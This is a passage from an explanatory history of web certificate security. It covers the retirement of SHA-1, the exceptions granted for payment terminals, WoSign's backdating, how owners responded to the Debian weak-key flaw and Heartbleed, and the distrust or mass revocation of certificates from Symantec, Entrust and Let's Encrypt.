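NIST reacted quickly, telling federal agencies in March 2006 to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical and to use its successor, the SHA-2 family, after 2010. SHA-2 had already been a standard for several years. But NIST did not keep to the 2010 date. It deprecated SHA-1 signatures in 2011 and, according to Leurent and Peyrin, forbade them only at the end of 2013.

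Commercial CAs had good reason to wait, because a CA that refused to issue SHA-1 certificates would have lost customers to one that still did. Some websites still wanted them because they had visitors with old versions of Windows XP that couldn't check SHA-2 signatures. A company that controlled a root store could remove this competitive risk by setting the same deadline for every CA. Microsoft was the first to do so, in November 2013, as SecurityWeek reported.

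Microsoft then proposed a common rule, which CAs and browser makers adopted on 16 October 2014. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 118* (2014) barred CAs from issuing new SHA-1 certificates to websites or subordinate CAs from 1 January 2016. Some accounts give the deadline as 31 December 2015, the last day issuance was allowed. The rule also advised CAs, from January 2015, not to issue SHA-1 certificates that would expire after 1 January 2017. It exempted root certificates because a browser trusts any root in its root store without relying on the signature.

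Google added pressure by changing Chrome's address bar. From late 2014, Chrome downgraded the padlock for websites whose SHA-1 certificates remained valid into 2017, and later for some whose certificates expired in 2016. Owners of long-lived certificates therefore saw a warning about two years before the block.

Even so, SHA-1 still accounted for 28.2% of certificate signatures in September 2015, according to a survey that Stevens and colleagues cite. The next month, members of the CA/Browser Forum were preparing a vote on whether to allow new SHA-1 certificates throughout 2016. The freestart team recommended against it, and the proposers withdrew the ballot. Mozilla (2015) considered rejecting all SHA-1 certificates from July 2016 instead of January 2017, and CIO's *Google joins Mozilla, Microsoft in pushing for early SHA-1 crypto cutoff* reported that Google and Microsoft were considering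 the same. None of the three imposed the full block before 2017.

Blocking SHA-1 could cut some users off from every secure website. Some companies and antivirus products intercept all of a user's secure connections and present their own certificates to the browser, and the block would reject those certificates if they used SHA-1. According to Mozilla's *SHA 1*, this caused trouble in January 2016, so in December Mozilla measured how common such products were. It then switched SHA-1 off for a small share of Firefox users at a time, and for everyone by Firefox 52. AffirmTrust's *SHA-1 Deprecation 2017*, a certificate seller's guide, listed planned dates of the end of January 2017 for Chrome and 14 February for Microsoft's browsers. Microsoft postponed its block to May.

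### Payment terminals that could not change

The hardest cases involved devices other than browsers, such as card terminals in shops, which check the certificate of the payment company's server much as a browser would. Setting up a separate system among vendors that didn't fully trust one another would have been difficult, so many manufacturers had copied a browser's root store into their terminals, often without asking the CAs. They rarely updated the terminals afterwards. As a result, browser makers ended up setting deadlines for devices they had never designed for and could not update.

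On 23 February 2016, Markham told Mozilla's public mailing list about a request from Worldpay, a large payment processor (*Proposed limited exception to SHA-1 issuance*, 2016). Worldpay had forgotten to renew some certificates before the deadline. It needed nine new ones within days, or more than 10,000 terminals would stop working. The terminals could not handle SHA-2, and they did not trust any of the old roots that browsers had already dropped.

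Markham of Mozilla proposed letting Worldpay's CA, Symantec, issue the certificates on strict conditions. They could last at most 90 days, Symantec had to publish them in public logs, and Firefox would treat them as revoked. Andrew Ayer, a participant in the discussion, replied that others would learn not to take deadlines seriously if Mozilla made an exception, and that revoking the nine certificates would do nothing about a secret certificate with the same hash. Richard Barnes of Mozilla answered that a collision attack requires a malicious applicant, that Worldpay was a known company, and that random serial numbers would reduce the risk further. Another participant pointed out that Worldpay could have bought one-year certificates in December with no conditions. Mozilla allowed the exception, but complained that Worldpay had asked less than two weeks before it needed the certificates.

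Other payment companies had the same problem, so in June 2016 Google proposed a formal procedure to the CA/Browser Forum (Whalley 2016, *Proposal of a SHA-1 exception procedure*). The CA had to publish the exact text of each certificate before signing it, then wait at least ten days while browser makers asked questions and cryptographers examined the text. In *SHA-1 exception First Data*, Lamb (2016) explains how this would obstruct an attacker. The browser makers could look for unexplained filler, or demand a small change that would ruin months of computation. The CA drafted the text, so the applicant had little control over it. An attacker would also have to deal with the reviewers openly and could make only a few attempts.

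The reviewers could also test for collision attacks, which use a limited number of known difference patterns. A program written by Stevens can recognise one file of a colliding pair without the other. For each pattern, it assumes that a second file exists and checks whether the differences between the two would cancel. Stevens (2016) checked a set of certificates for the first applicant, the payment company TSYS, in about a seventh of a second. Google had already run the program on the drafts and found no evidence of collisions.

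The people involved did not always follow the procedure. In July, Symantec accidentally signed eight real certificates when it should only have prepared drafts. Mozilla recorded Symantec's explanation that it never released them. The browser makers then approved TSYS certificates that lasted until 9 February 2017, past the procedure's limit of 31 December 2016.

That mistake complicated the largest request, which Symantec submitted on behalf of First Data on 29 September 2016. First Data's certificates would expire on 27 October, and about 300,000 devices, roughly a quarter of those using its network, could not yet accept SHA-2. In answers posted by Symantec (Coclin, 2016, *SHA-1 exception request*), First Data explained that many merchants had inherited their terminals with the business and might not know who maintained them. First Data had given merchants a deadline of 30 June, moved it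 to 1 August when large merchants and banks asked for more time, and only then checked who was ready. In a later reply, it counted more than 1,200 kinds of terminals and payment applications, most of them outside its control, and noted that the payment industry's own security rules did not yet prohibit SHA-1.

First Data also planned to switch its servers to SHA-2 for short periods at varying times, so that outdated terminals would fail and their owners would call for help. This was a sensible way to reach people who ignored letters, but it was due to start only nine days before the certificates expired.

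Markham granted the exception on 13 October, with 31 December as the latest expiry date, although First Data had asked for March. Symantec proposed issuing certificates with the March date and revoking them at the end of December, which would have avoided another review. Google refused, and Sleevi (2016) argued in *SHA-1 exception request* that revocation would protect only some users and would not discourage companies from missing deadlines. Symantec prepared new drafts with the December date, and Mozilla approved them on 20 October.

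In December First Data (2016) returned to ask for the same February date as TSYS. It estimated that about 10% of merchants on the affected systems would be unable to take payments after New Year's Eve, and complained that the browser makers were favouring a competitor. Mozilla declined on 20 December. First Data had told the Forum that software vendors could test against SHA-2 certificates from November 2014, but the earliest such certificate Lamb could find for its test server dated from June 2016.

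The refusal had more to do with fairness than with cryptography. First Data was not a plausible attacker, and the review made a collision very unlikely. But as Markham explained, other companies had worked hard to meet the deadline, and another extension would have rewarded a company that had not.

Markham's most worrying argument, in *SHA-1 exception request* (2016), was that First Data either thought SHA-1 posed little risk and had not really hurried, or would need up to 18 months to deal with even a severe flaw of a different kind in its terminals. First Data said that in a severe case it would disconnect the affected devices. Markham doubted that it could, because the company seemed to know too little about which devices were connected.

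### WoSign's false dates

In 2016, browsers identified forbidden SHA-1 certificates by their start date, which the issuing CA sets. WoSign, a Chinese CA that had voted for the ban, got around the deadline by issuing SHA-1 certificates that year with start dates in December 2015.

Public logs exposed some of WoSign's backdated certificates. A log adds a signed timestamp when it accepts a certificate, and Mozilla found three WoSign certificates that were logged after 1 January 2016 but had start dates in December 2015. Its investigators used unusual patterns in WoSign's output to identify 62 suspicious certificates in all. WoSign first denied the backdating and then admitted to 64 cases, according to the PKI Consortium (2016).

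Google (2016) concluded that WoSign had acted knowingly, and decided that Chrome would reject any certificate that WoSign or its subsidiary StartCom issued after 21 October 2016. Mozilla planned the same cut-off for Firefox. This cut-off also relied on the start dates that WoSign wrote in its certificates, so Mozilla proposed removing the companies' roots immediately and permanently if it found more backdating.

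Other violations look more like carelessness. In January 2016, *SHA1 certs issued this year chaining to included roots* (Reiss, 2016) reported new SHA-1 certificates from two subordinate CAs. *SHA-1 serverAuth cert issued by Trustis in November 2016* (Stradling, 2017) reported another that had gone unrevoked for about three months.

### Prudent or lucky?

The earlier failure of MD5 shows what could have happened with SHA-1. Researchers published full MD5 collisions in 2004 and made a rogue CA certificate in 2008, yet a Microsoft licensing service still signed certificates with MD5. In May 2012 researchers discovered Flame, espionage software that was spreading in the Middle East. Its operators had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft signature. When they intercepted a Windows computer's connection to Microsoft's update service, the computer installed Flame as if it were a genuine update.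 Stevens and colleagues link Flame to state actors. The attackers needed only one neglected service because every Windows computer trusted its signatures.

Flame also showed that attackers can be ahead of published research. Its makers used an unpublished chosen-prefix method, as Stevens found by applying his detection technique to the forged certificate alone.

Nobody has publicly reported a forged SHA-1 website certificate. The order of the retirement steps is part of the reason. A forger needs a CA to sign one of two certificates that share a SHA-1 hash, so once CAs stopped signing with SHA-1, better attacks could no longer produce new forgeries. Symantec used this argument to ask for later expiry dates. However, someone who had obtained a signature in 2015 could have kept the other certificate for later use, with any expiry date they had chosen. Browsers therefore still had to reject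 SHA-1 altogether.

The schedule also left a reasonable margin against publicly known attacks. CAs stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates a year before the first full collision and about four years before the first chosen-prefix collision. When browsers began blocking SHA-1 certificates in January 2017, the best published chosen-prefix attack needed about 2^77 computations, roughly 10,000 times as many as Leurent and Peyrin's attack.

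The margin against secret attacks is unknown. Leurent and Peyrin got most of their improvement from better methods rather than faster machines, so a government team as skilled as the one behind Flame could have found the same methods years earlier. A forged certificate used against a few people might never have reached a researcher who could test it.

The timing also involved some luck. According to the freestart team, the industry based its 2017 date on Schneier's forecast, which the team estimated was almost two years too optimistic. Forum members were preparing to vote on another year of issuance when the new estimate came out. The industry ordered its steps prudently but started too late, since a secure replacement was available in 2006 and most of the web did little until 2013.

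### What is left of SHA-1

In January 2026, ten years after the ban on new SHA-1 certificates, *Voting Period Begins* (Dickson, 2026) reported that some subordinate CAs still had unexpired certificates signed with SHA-1 and that some CAs still used it to sign their revocation lists. Members of the CA/Browser Forum voted to end both uses (Zacharopoulos, 2026, *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC097*). CAs had until 15 September 2026 to revoke the old certificates.

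That rule covers only the public web. Browser makers had still allowed SHA-1 for some other uses, and Wilson (2022) noted in *Policy 2.8* that Mozilla's rules permitted SHA-1 signatures on email certificates. Leurent and Peyrin found in 2020 that many programs other than browsers accepted SHA-1 certificates, and that some signatures in DNSSEC, which protects the internet's address system, still used it. Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to code, was built on SHA-1, and most existing Git projects still use it to identify their files. Old devices can also use certificates issued under roots that browsers have dropped, and the Forum's rules do not cover those roots.

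Some remaining uses of SHA-1 are fairly safe. NIST still permits it for checking old signatures and for message authentication codes, which two parties with a shared secret key use to detect tampering. The known collision attacks do not break these codes. But NIST decided in 2022 to end all use of SHA-1 for protecting new data by 31 December 2030. Validated cryptographic products that still offer SHA-1 as an approved algorithm after that date will go on a NIST historical list. As of February 2025, NIST had not begun drafting the revised standard that will remove SHA-1.

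### The next migration

The same institutions now have to replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, because a large enough quantum computer could compute private keys from public ones. NIST published the first three standards for replacements in August 2024. Its draft timetable of November 2024 would deprecate the most common key sizes after 2030 and forbid all the vulnerable signature and key-exchange methods after 2035. From January 2027, the National Security Agency will generally require new equipment for US national security systems to support the replacements.

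Under this timetable, as under its SHA-1 policy, NIST first discourages the use of an algorithm and later forbids it. The main difference is that NIST has set the dates before anyone can carry out the attack. Estimates of the computing resources the attack requires are falling, though, as they did for SHA-1. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and the Swedish researcher Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would take 20 million quantum bits, and in 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million.

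NIST's 2025 guidance on crypto-agility cites SHA-1 as an example of how compatibility with old systems can delay a transition. It advises organisations to keep an inventory of where they use each algorithm and to design software so that they can replace one without rewriting everything around it. First Data lacked such an inventory for most of its terminals. The guidance also treats hardware as especially difficult. Estonia could change algorithms on its identity cards in 2017 only because the chips already contained a second algorithm.

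Devices will need more spare capacity for the move to post-quantum signatures than they did for the move from SHA-1. SHA-256, the usual replacement for SHA-1, adds 12 bytes to a hash and leaves the length of an RSA signature unchanged. The smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 256 for 2048-bit RSA and 64 for a common elliptic-curve method. A device with little memory or a fixed message format may have no room for them, even if its maker can still update the software.

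## Debian's weak keys and Heartbleed: how fast owners replace keys (2008 and 2014)

In 2008 and 2014, each owner of an ordinary web server decided whether and when to replace its keys. Nobody could force them to, in the way that Estonia could suspend every unrepaired identity card in one night or browser makers could set a date after which SHA-1 certificates stopped working. Two flaws in OpenSSL, the cryptographic library on most of those servers, let researchers measure how owners responded. After the first, in Debian's version of the library, about half of the affected certificates had no sound replacement almost six months later. After the second, Heartbleed, most owners soon fixed their software but kept keys that attackers might have stolen.

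### 294,912 possible keys

Debian is a version of Linux popular on servers, and other versions such as Ubuntu are built from it. In September 2006 Debian's developers changed their copy of OpenSSL to stop warnings from a tool that looks for memory errors. OpenSSL's random number generator mixes unpredictable data into a pool and computes its output from the pool. After the change, it mixed in the length of each piece of data but not the contents. The process ID, one of 32,768 numbers that Linux assigns to running programs, was almost the only input that still varied.

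Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009), in *When Private Keys are Public*, generated every key that the usual command could have produced. Combining 32,768 process IDs, three processor types and three variants of a start-up file gave 294,912 keys for each key length. An attacker could compute the same list in hours or days and then look up any public key in it. Each 2048-bit ROCA key cost hundreds or thousands of dollars to break, but an attacker could use one list to break every affected Debian key of a given length.

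Luciano Bello reported the flaw, and Debian announced it on 13 May 2008, about 20 months after the change. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) is a first-person account of finding it nearly a year earlier and not reporting it. *How I Tripped Over the Debian Weak Keys Vulnerability* (2024) describes how someone at a hosting company came across GitHub users with colliding keys in March 2008. Attackers could have noticed the same things.

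Debian's software update only made future keys secure. Owners also had to find and replace every key that an affected machine had generated since 2006, including keys they had moved to other machines. Debian's instructions had separate entries for remote login, mail servers, private networks and the Tor anonymity network, among others.

### Six months of daily scans

Yilek's team wanted to study servers that people actually used. The security office of the University of California, San Diego, gave them 59,100 addresses to which people on campus had made secure connections in the previous eight weeks. From 17 May 2008, four days after the announcement, the researchers tried to connect to each address about once a day for 173 days and recorded its certificate. Of the 51,838 servers that responded at least once, 751 had a weak key.

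The team found that 30% of the vulnerable servers still had weak keys on the last day. Some owners used one certificate on many servers, so the team also grouped servers by certificate. Of the 473 groups, 49% never got a sound key during the study, although a few of these had stopped responding. The 49% figure is a better guide to how owners behave, because owners with several servers tended to repair them faster and count for more in the 30% figure.

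Earlier studies of serious software flaws had found that the number of vulnerable machines halved every 10 to 20 days at first and then barely changed. Owners replaced weak Debian keys much more gradually and were still replacing them after five months. Many may have been making routine replacements rather than responding to the flaw, since certificates at the time usually lasted a year or two and 34% of all the servers in the study changed theirs during the 173 days. Owners of weak keys at first replaced them faster than this background rate, but the difference peaked around day 45 and then faded.

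Routine renewal did not always replace a weak key. In 24 cases, a certificate authority (CA) signed the same weak key again after the announcement. The main CAs were trying to detect weak keys by then but evidently missed some.

The scans started too late to catch owners who replaced their keys in the first few days. To estimate how many did, Yilek and colleagues asked VeriSign, the largest certificate authority, about 366 certificates it had issued around that time. Fewer than 10% of these replaced a certificate that VeriSign had revoked, and only three of the revoked certificates had weak keys. This suggests that at least VeriSign's customers did not rush to replace weak keys, but the team did not check the keys of the certificates that VeriSign had not revoked.

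### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in how OpenSSL handled a feature that lets one computer check whether another is still connected. The first computer sends a short text and states its length, and the second sends the text back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the text it had received. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 65,535, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of whatever came next in the server's memory. By repeating this, the attacker could collect passwords and sometimes the server's private key. OpenSSL kept no log of these messages, so owners could not find out afterwards whether they had been attacked.

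The faulty version of OpenSSL came out in March 2012. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, gives the dates of the flaw's discovery. Neel Mehta of Google found it on 21 March 2014, and Google repaired its own servers that day but told OpenSSL's developers only on 1 April. The Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently on 2 April, and the public learned of it on 7 April. A few large companies, including Cloudflare and Akamai, had advance warning, but Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper did not, so many of their users had to wait for a fix.

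### Patching, re-keying and revoking

Patching the server stopped further leaks, but someone who had already copied the private key could still impersonate the website. They could also decrypt traffic they had recorded, unless the connection had forward secrecy, which relies on a fresh temporary key each time. Durumeric and colleagues found forward secrecy in only 44% of the connections they observed in May 2014. A patched server that keeps its old key passes every scan for the flaw, but its signature no longer proves that the server made it. The same was true of a patched Debian server that kept its old key, because that key was still on the list of 294,912.

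Re-keying protects a server's new connections from anyone who only records them. But a thief still has the old key, and the old certificate is public. Netcraft warned in *Heartbleed certificate revocation tsunami yet to arrive* that an attacker could use both to keep impersonating the site until someone revoked the certificate. Owners and CAs revoked more than 80,000 certificates in the first week, but Mutton (2014) pointed out in *Certificate revocation* that the main browsers' revocation checks could still leave users exposed.

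Owners were much better at the first step than at the other two. Durumeric and colleagues scanned the million most popular websites and random samples of all internet addresses. They estimated that between 24% and 55% of the popular sites with secure connections were vulnerable when the bug was announced. Only five of the top 100 sites were still vulnerable after 22 hours, and none after 48. Among the popular secure sites, the vulnerable share fell from 11.5% on 9 April to 3.1% on 4 June, with most of the drop in the first two weeks. Their scanner missed up to about a tenth of vulnerable machines, so the true shares were slightly higher. Kudelski Security's *Heartbleed lets patch the internet* (2014) reported similar results from a scan of the whole internet, with the number of vulnerable servers falling from 1.76 million on 10 April to 1.47 million three days later.

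Of every 1,000 popular sites still vulnerable to Heartbleed on 9 April 2014, about 730 had patched a month later. Only 101 had replaced their certificate, and 14 of those had reused the old key, which made the replacement useless. About 19 had revoked the old certificate.

These figures leave out owners who patched in the first two days and were probably more careful. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues included them in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*. They looked for servers that supported the heartbeat feature but lacked another feature found in the only other library the servers were likely to be using, and concluded that these must have run a vulnerable OpenSSL at some point. This method identified 98.1% of the servers that others had already confirmed as vulnerable. They then used roughly weekly scans of the whole internet to see which certificates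 owners had replaced, and the CAs' published lists to see which they had revoked.

| | Durumeric and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted | Popular sites still vulnerable two days after the announcement | Popular sites' certificates on servers that had ever been vulnerable |
| Period | One month | Three weeks |
| Patched | 73% | About 90% |
| Certificate replaced | 10.1% | 26.7% |
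| Old certificate revoked | About 2% | Under 13% |
| Old key in the new certificate | 14% of replacements | 4.1% of replacements |

The 4.1% may be too high. Zhang and colleagues attributed 36,781 certificate replacements to Heartbleed and found that 912 of them, or 2.5%, reused the old key. By either figure, few owners in their wider sample made this mistake. More often, owners replaced the key but didn't revoke the old certificate, which was left unrevoked in 60% of their Heartbleed replacements.

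Revocations dropped every weekend, which suggests that people were the bottleneck. The CAs' publishing schedules did not cause the delay, since 95% of the revocation lists were less than a day old. Zhang's team asked a few administrators for their reasons and got seven replies. Some considered their servers unimportant. Others thought they had patched quickly enough, although the flaw had been there for two years. Dumitraș (2014), a member of the team, concluded that many administrators did not understand why they had to revoke the old certificate as well.

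Durumeric and colleagues searched stored traffic from four networks and found no Heartbleed attacks from before the bug was announced. The first came about 21 hours after the announcement. A site that patched within hours therefore probably escaped the mass scanning, but records from four networks can't rule out a targeted theft elsewhere. Owners patched Heartbleed faster than they had replaced Debian's weak keys, but they replaced their certificates more slowly than after the Debian flaw, probably because Debian's weak keys were certainly compromised, while keys exposed to Heartbleed might not have been stolen.

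Mass revocation was also expensive. Cloudflare, which managed certificates for many websites, decided to revoke all of its customers' certificates, and its CA revoked 56,353 in two days. The CA's revocation list grew from 2 kilobytes to 4.7 megabytes, and Cloudflare estimated that distributing it would cost $400,000 a month.

### The long tail

Zhang and colleagues found that the share of vulnerable certificates still unrevoked x days after the announcement closely followed the formula

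0.179e^(−0.073x) + 0.830

The first term represents owners who were going to act, and it halves every nine and a half days. The second stands for certificates that nobody was going to revoke. For 1,000 vulnerable certificates, the formula gives these numbers:

| Days after the announcement | Still unrevoked |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 937 |
| 14 | 894 |
| 21 | 869 |
| 56 | 833 |
| 112 | 830 |

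(The formula gives 1,009 for day 0 because the fit is not exact.) Owners revoke 63 certificates in the first week. The fitted curve never falls to half the original number, whereas revoking 6.3% of the remaining certificates every week would reach half in about eleven weeks. The last two rows extend the curve beyond the three weeks of data, and they overestimate revocations, since 86% of the certificates were still unrevoked after 16 weeks.

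The rest would keep working until they expired. A fifth of the certificates that owners had replaced but not revoked were valid for at least two more years, and some until 2020.

A few large owners can change such a curve abruptly. On 9 April, ten networks, mostly belonging to hosting companies, contained more than half of all servers vulnerable to Heartbleed. When several of them patched on 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share of secure servers worldwide fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day.

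Weak Debian keys have stayed in use even longer. A 2013 survey found them on 31,111 servers that accept remote logins, or 0.34% of those surveyed (cited in Heninger 2017, *Random number generation done wrong*). In early 2024, Böck found them in hundreds of systems for signing email, including some at Cisco, Oracle and GitHub (Böck 2024, *The Debian OpenSSL bug and other Public Private Keys*). By then the flaw had been public for almost 16 years, and anyone could download the tools to test for it.

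All the repair curves come from public servers that researchers could scan from outside and whose owners were free to do nothing. Nobody has comparable measurements for closed systems whose operators take orders from a central authority. Estonia's central campaign got owners to renew 95% of the cards in electronic use within seven months, so the web's rates are a poor guide to how fast a centrally run fleet would replace its keys. They are more relevant where many organisations hold the devices and nobody can compel them to act.

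### Telling owners directly

Three weeks after Heartbleed became public, Durumeric's team tested whether direct warnings would prompt patching. They found the contact address for each network that still had vulnerable machines, split the contacts at random into two groups, and emailed the first on 28 April and the second on 7 May. After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had started patching, compared with 26.8% of the second, which had not yet been emailed. Once the second group had also been warned, both reached about 57%.

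The warnings clearly helped, but the experiment counted a contact as having patched as soon as one machine on its list was patched, even if hundreds of others were not. It also did not test whether the emails led anyone to replace a key. The researchers left out embedded devices such as printers, firewalls and security cameras, which made up 56% of the vulnerable machines, because the owners probably had no way to patch them. All seventeen contacts who answered a follow-up survey had already known about Heartbleed, and they usually explained the unpatched machines by saying they had overlooked them or did not control them.

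Later experiments with other website flaws were less encouraging. *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016) describes 35,832 reports, of which only 2,064 reached someone. Owners who read a report fixed the problem about 40% of the time, but 74.5% of the websites were still exploitable after a month. In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues tried again with more than 24,000 domains, after studies in which most systems stayed unpatched despite the warnings. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied the more forceful method of cutting off a vulnerable machine's connection until its owner has repaired it.

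A recent case shows that the response to a warning can depend on who receives it. In *Private key leaks*, Ferry and Valadon (2026) matched private keys accidentally published on GitHub and DockerHub, two sites for sharing software, with public records of certificates. They found 2,622 certificates that were still valid in September 2025. According to SC Media, the researchers and their colleagues emailed more than 600 organisations, and 9% replied. After three weeks, the researchers went to the CAs instead. According to GitGuardian's *Certificates Exposed*, they proved each leak by signing a message with the leaked key, and the CAs revoked within 48 hours most of the 2,200 certificates they were sent. Unlike the owners, the CAs had binding deadlines for revocation.

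## Phased distrust and forced revocation of web certificates (2017–2026)

Website owners can ignore a warning, as many did after Heartbleed, but they have to act once their certificate stops working. Browser makers can force them to act by distrusting the certificate authority (CA) that issued the certificate, and the CA can do the same by revoking it. Both have done so on a large scale since 2017, usually on dates they announced in advance. But in the largest cases, so many owners were unprepared that the browser makers or the CA relaxed the deadline.

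### Removing Symantec

In 2015 Symantec disclosed that it had issued 23 test certificates for the domains of Google, Opera and three other organisations without their knowledge. Within minutes, Google found more in the public Certificate Transparency logs. Symantec then found another 164, plus 2,458 certificates for domains that nobody had registered. From 1 June 2016, Symantec had to log every certificate it issued.

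On 19 January 2017, a post on Mozilla's public mailing list drew attention to more suspicious certificates. Symantec had let four outside companies approve certificates on its behalf, and one of them, CrossCert in South Korea, had wrongly issued 127. According to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, CrossCert's employees had overridden compliance warnings in Symantec's system, and Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides. Symantec relied on outside audits of these partners but had not noticed that CrossCert had narrowed its audit to save money.

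Google soon cited a figure of at least 30,000 certificates, roughly the total that the four partners had issued (more than 10,000 by CrossCert and more than 20,000 by the others). The number of confirmed errors was 127. Symantec promised to recheck CrossCert's certificates and any others with deficient checks, but it judged the other partners' checks from those partners' own records, which the poor audits had already put in doubt.

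Browser makers had blocked DigiNotar within about a week, but Symantec was far bigger. *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017) reproduces Google's estimate that Symantec had issued more than 30% of all certificates valid in January 2015. In March 2017, Google first proposed that Chrome lower the maximum lifetime it accepted for Symantec certificates from 33 months to nine over six releases. If Google later had to remove Symantec completely, every site could then have moved to another issuer within nine months.

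After four months of public argument, Google settled on two cut-offs instead. Chrome would first reject certificates issued before 1 June 2016, when the logging began, and later everything from Symantec's old systems. Symantec could not have evaded the first cut-off by backdating certificates, as WoSign had done, because Chrome was rejecting the older ones. Google originally wanted to start in August 2017, and Markham proposed 1 December. Google chose April 2018 because an October start would have given owners too little notice, and the next few releases clashed with the end-of-year period when many companies freeze changes to their systems.

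The plan also required an independent company to run Symantec's certificate issuance. Symantec chose DigiCert, a competitor, then sold it the whole business for $950 million in cash and about a 30% stake in DigiCert, according to DigiCert and Symantec's *DigiCert Completes Acquisition of Symantec's Website Security* (2017). DigiCert (2018) reported replacing Symantec's issuing systems in one month. It also offered affected customers free replacement certificates.

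| Date | Step | Sites still affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 July 2017 | Google announces the final plan | |
| 31 October 2017 | DigiCert completes the purchase | |
| 1 December 2017 | DigiCert's systems take over issuance | |
| Early March 2018 | | About 1% of websites, by the first cut-off |
| April 2018 | Chrome 66 applies the first cut-off | |
| 9 May 2018 | Firefox 60 applies it | Under 0.15% |
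| Late July 2018 | | 3.5% of the top million sites, by the second cut-off |
| 11 September 2018 | | 1–2% of the top million |
| 10 October 2018 | Mozilla postpones the second cut-off | Well over 1% of the top million |
| October 2018 | Chrome 70 begins to apply it | |

Most of the percentages come from Mozilla, and the September figure comes from Rowley (2018), *Majority of Companies Prepared for Upcoming Chrome 70 Distrust*, an article on DigiCert's website. They show that many owners acted only in the last few months, although they had more than a year's notice of the second cut-off. In *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust*, Mozilla suggested that the remaining owners either had not heard about the cut-off or were waiting for the final date. Mozilla moved the block from Firefox 63 to Firefox 64. Google kept its date but applied the block to a small share of Chrome users first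 and extended it to everyone over several weeks, as Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes. Owners could therefore hear complaints from a few visitors before the block reached the rest.

The removal took 21 months from the post on Mozilla's list. Throughout that time, users kept relying on an issuer in which Google had publicly lost confidence. This was defensible because the problem was careless checking, and nobody had found an intruder with access to Symantec's signing keys. Google also reserved the right to move faster if new information showed a greater risk. An intrusion like DigiNotar's would have forced browser makers to choose between exposing their users and breaking much of the web.

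### Entrust: refusing only new certificates

In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, one of the oldest CAs. Dickson (2024), in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, listed more than six years of broken rules (some broken knowingly), late and incomplete incident reports, and unkept promises, with no single serious incident among them. Many of the failures concerned certificates that Entrust should have revoked sooner.

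Under the plan in Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), Chrome rejected Entrust certificates issued after 11 November 2024 and kept accepting older ones until they expired. No certificate could last longer than 398 days, so the last of the older ones expired by mid-December 2025. Owners could switch to another CA at their next renewal, which avoided the rush that Symantec's customers had faced.

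Chrome decided which certificates were new by their earliest timestamp from a public log, because a CA can backdate its own certificates but not the timestamps in another organisation's log. Google used the same method in 2025 against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary.

The method suits an issuer that has become unreliable but probably hasn't issued many dangerous certificates. It would not have protected the DigiNotar victims in Iran, because the attackers already had their certificate.

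### Let's Encrypt's three million certificates

When only some of the certificates from a certificate authority (CA) are faulty, the CA has to revoke those. Under the CA/Browser Forum's rules, it has 24 hours if, for example, it has evidence that it did not properly check who controlled a domain, and five days for many other breaches of the rules. Nobody can grant an exemption. Mozilla's policy leaves the CA to decide whether revoking on time would do more harm than breaking the rule, and a CA that misses the deadline has to publicly explain why.

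Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that issues free certificates through automated software, faced this decision in 2020. Domain owners can publish a CAA record, which lists the CAs allowed to issue certificates for their domain. Let's Encrypt checked this record when an applicant proved control of a domain, and relied on that proof for up to 30 days. If the applicant requested a certificate more than eight hours after the proof, the software had to check the record again. But when a certificate had ten names that needed rechecking, the software checked one of them ten times.

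Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020) provisionally dates the bug to July 2019. Staff confirmed it at 03:08 UTC on 29 February 2020, stopped issuing certificates two minutes later and deployed a fix by 05:22. The bug affected about three million certificates, or 2.6% of those in use. Very few were likely to be dangerous, because someone would have had to request a certificate after the domain's owner had added a record forbidding it. Let's Encrypt found 445 certificates for domains with such a record and revoked them as its highest priority.

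It asked for an exemption for the rest, and Mozilla replied that it did not grant exemptions. Let's Encrypt's *Incomplete revocation for CAA rechecking bug* (2020) reports that the CA revoked 1,711,396 certificates (56%) within the five days and deliberately left 1,336,893 in place. Scans showed that websites were still using most of these. Let's Encrypt feared that visitors who met an error page would search for a way around it. The top Google result for Firefox's error message was advice to switch off revocation checking, and visitors who followed it would probably never switch checking back on.

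| Date in 2020 | Days since discovery | Still valid | Expected from expiry alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 March | 5 | 1,336,893 | |
| 27 March | 27 | 685,234 | 870,074 |
| 13 April | 44 | 496,523 | 726,022 |
| 4 May | 65 | 124,940 | 532,821 |
| 26 May | 87 | 18,111 | 145,672 |
| 29 May | 90 | 0 | |

The last column is the forecast Let's Encrypt made soon after the deadline. The numbers fell faster than forecast because Let's Encrypt checked twice a week which certificates had been replaced by their owners and revoked those. They reached zero after 90 days because no Let's Encrypt certificate lasted longer than that. After Heartbleed, by contrast, some unrevoked certificates stayed valid for years.

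Owners also acted much faster than after Heartbleed, when they replaced about a quarter of the popular sites' vulnerable certificates in three weeks. The 56% somewhat overstates how well they responded, though. According to Let's Encrypt, about a million of the affected certificates were duplicates, because the bug mostly affected sites that renewed very often.

The decision was reasonable for such a minor bug. But Let's Encrypt admitted that the same argument would apply whenever a CA had to revoke millions of certificates at once. The deadline is therefore hardest to enforce when a failure affects the most certificates, and a CA might face the same pressure to wait after a much more dangerous mistake.

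### DigiCert and the court order

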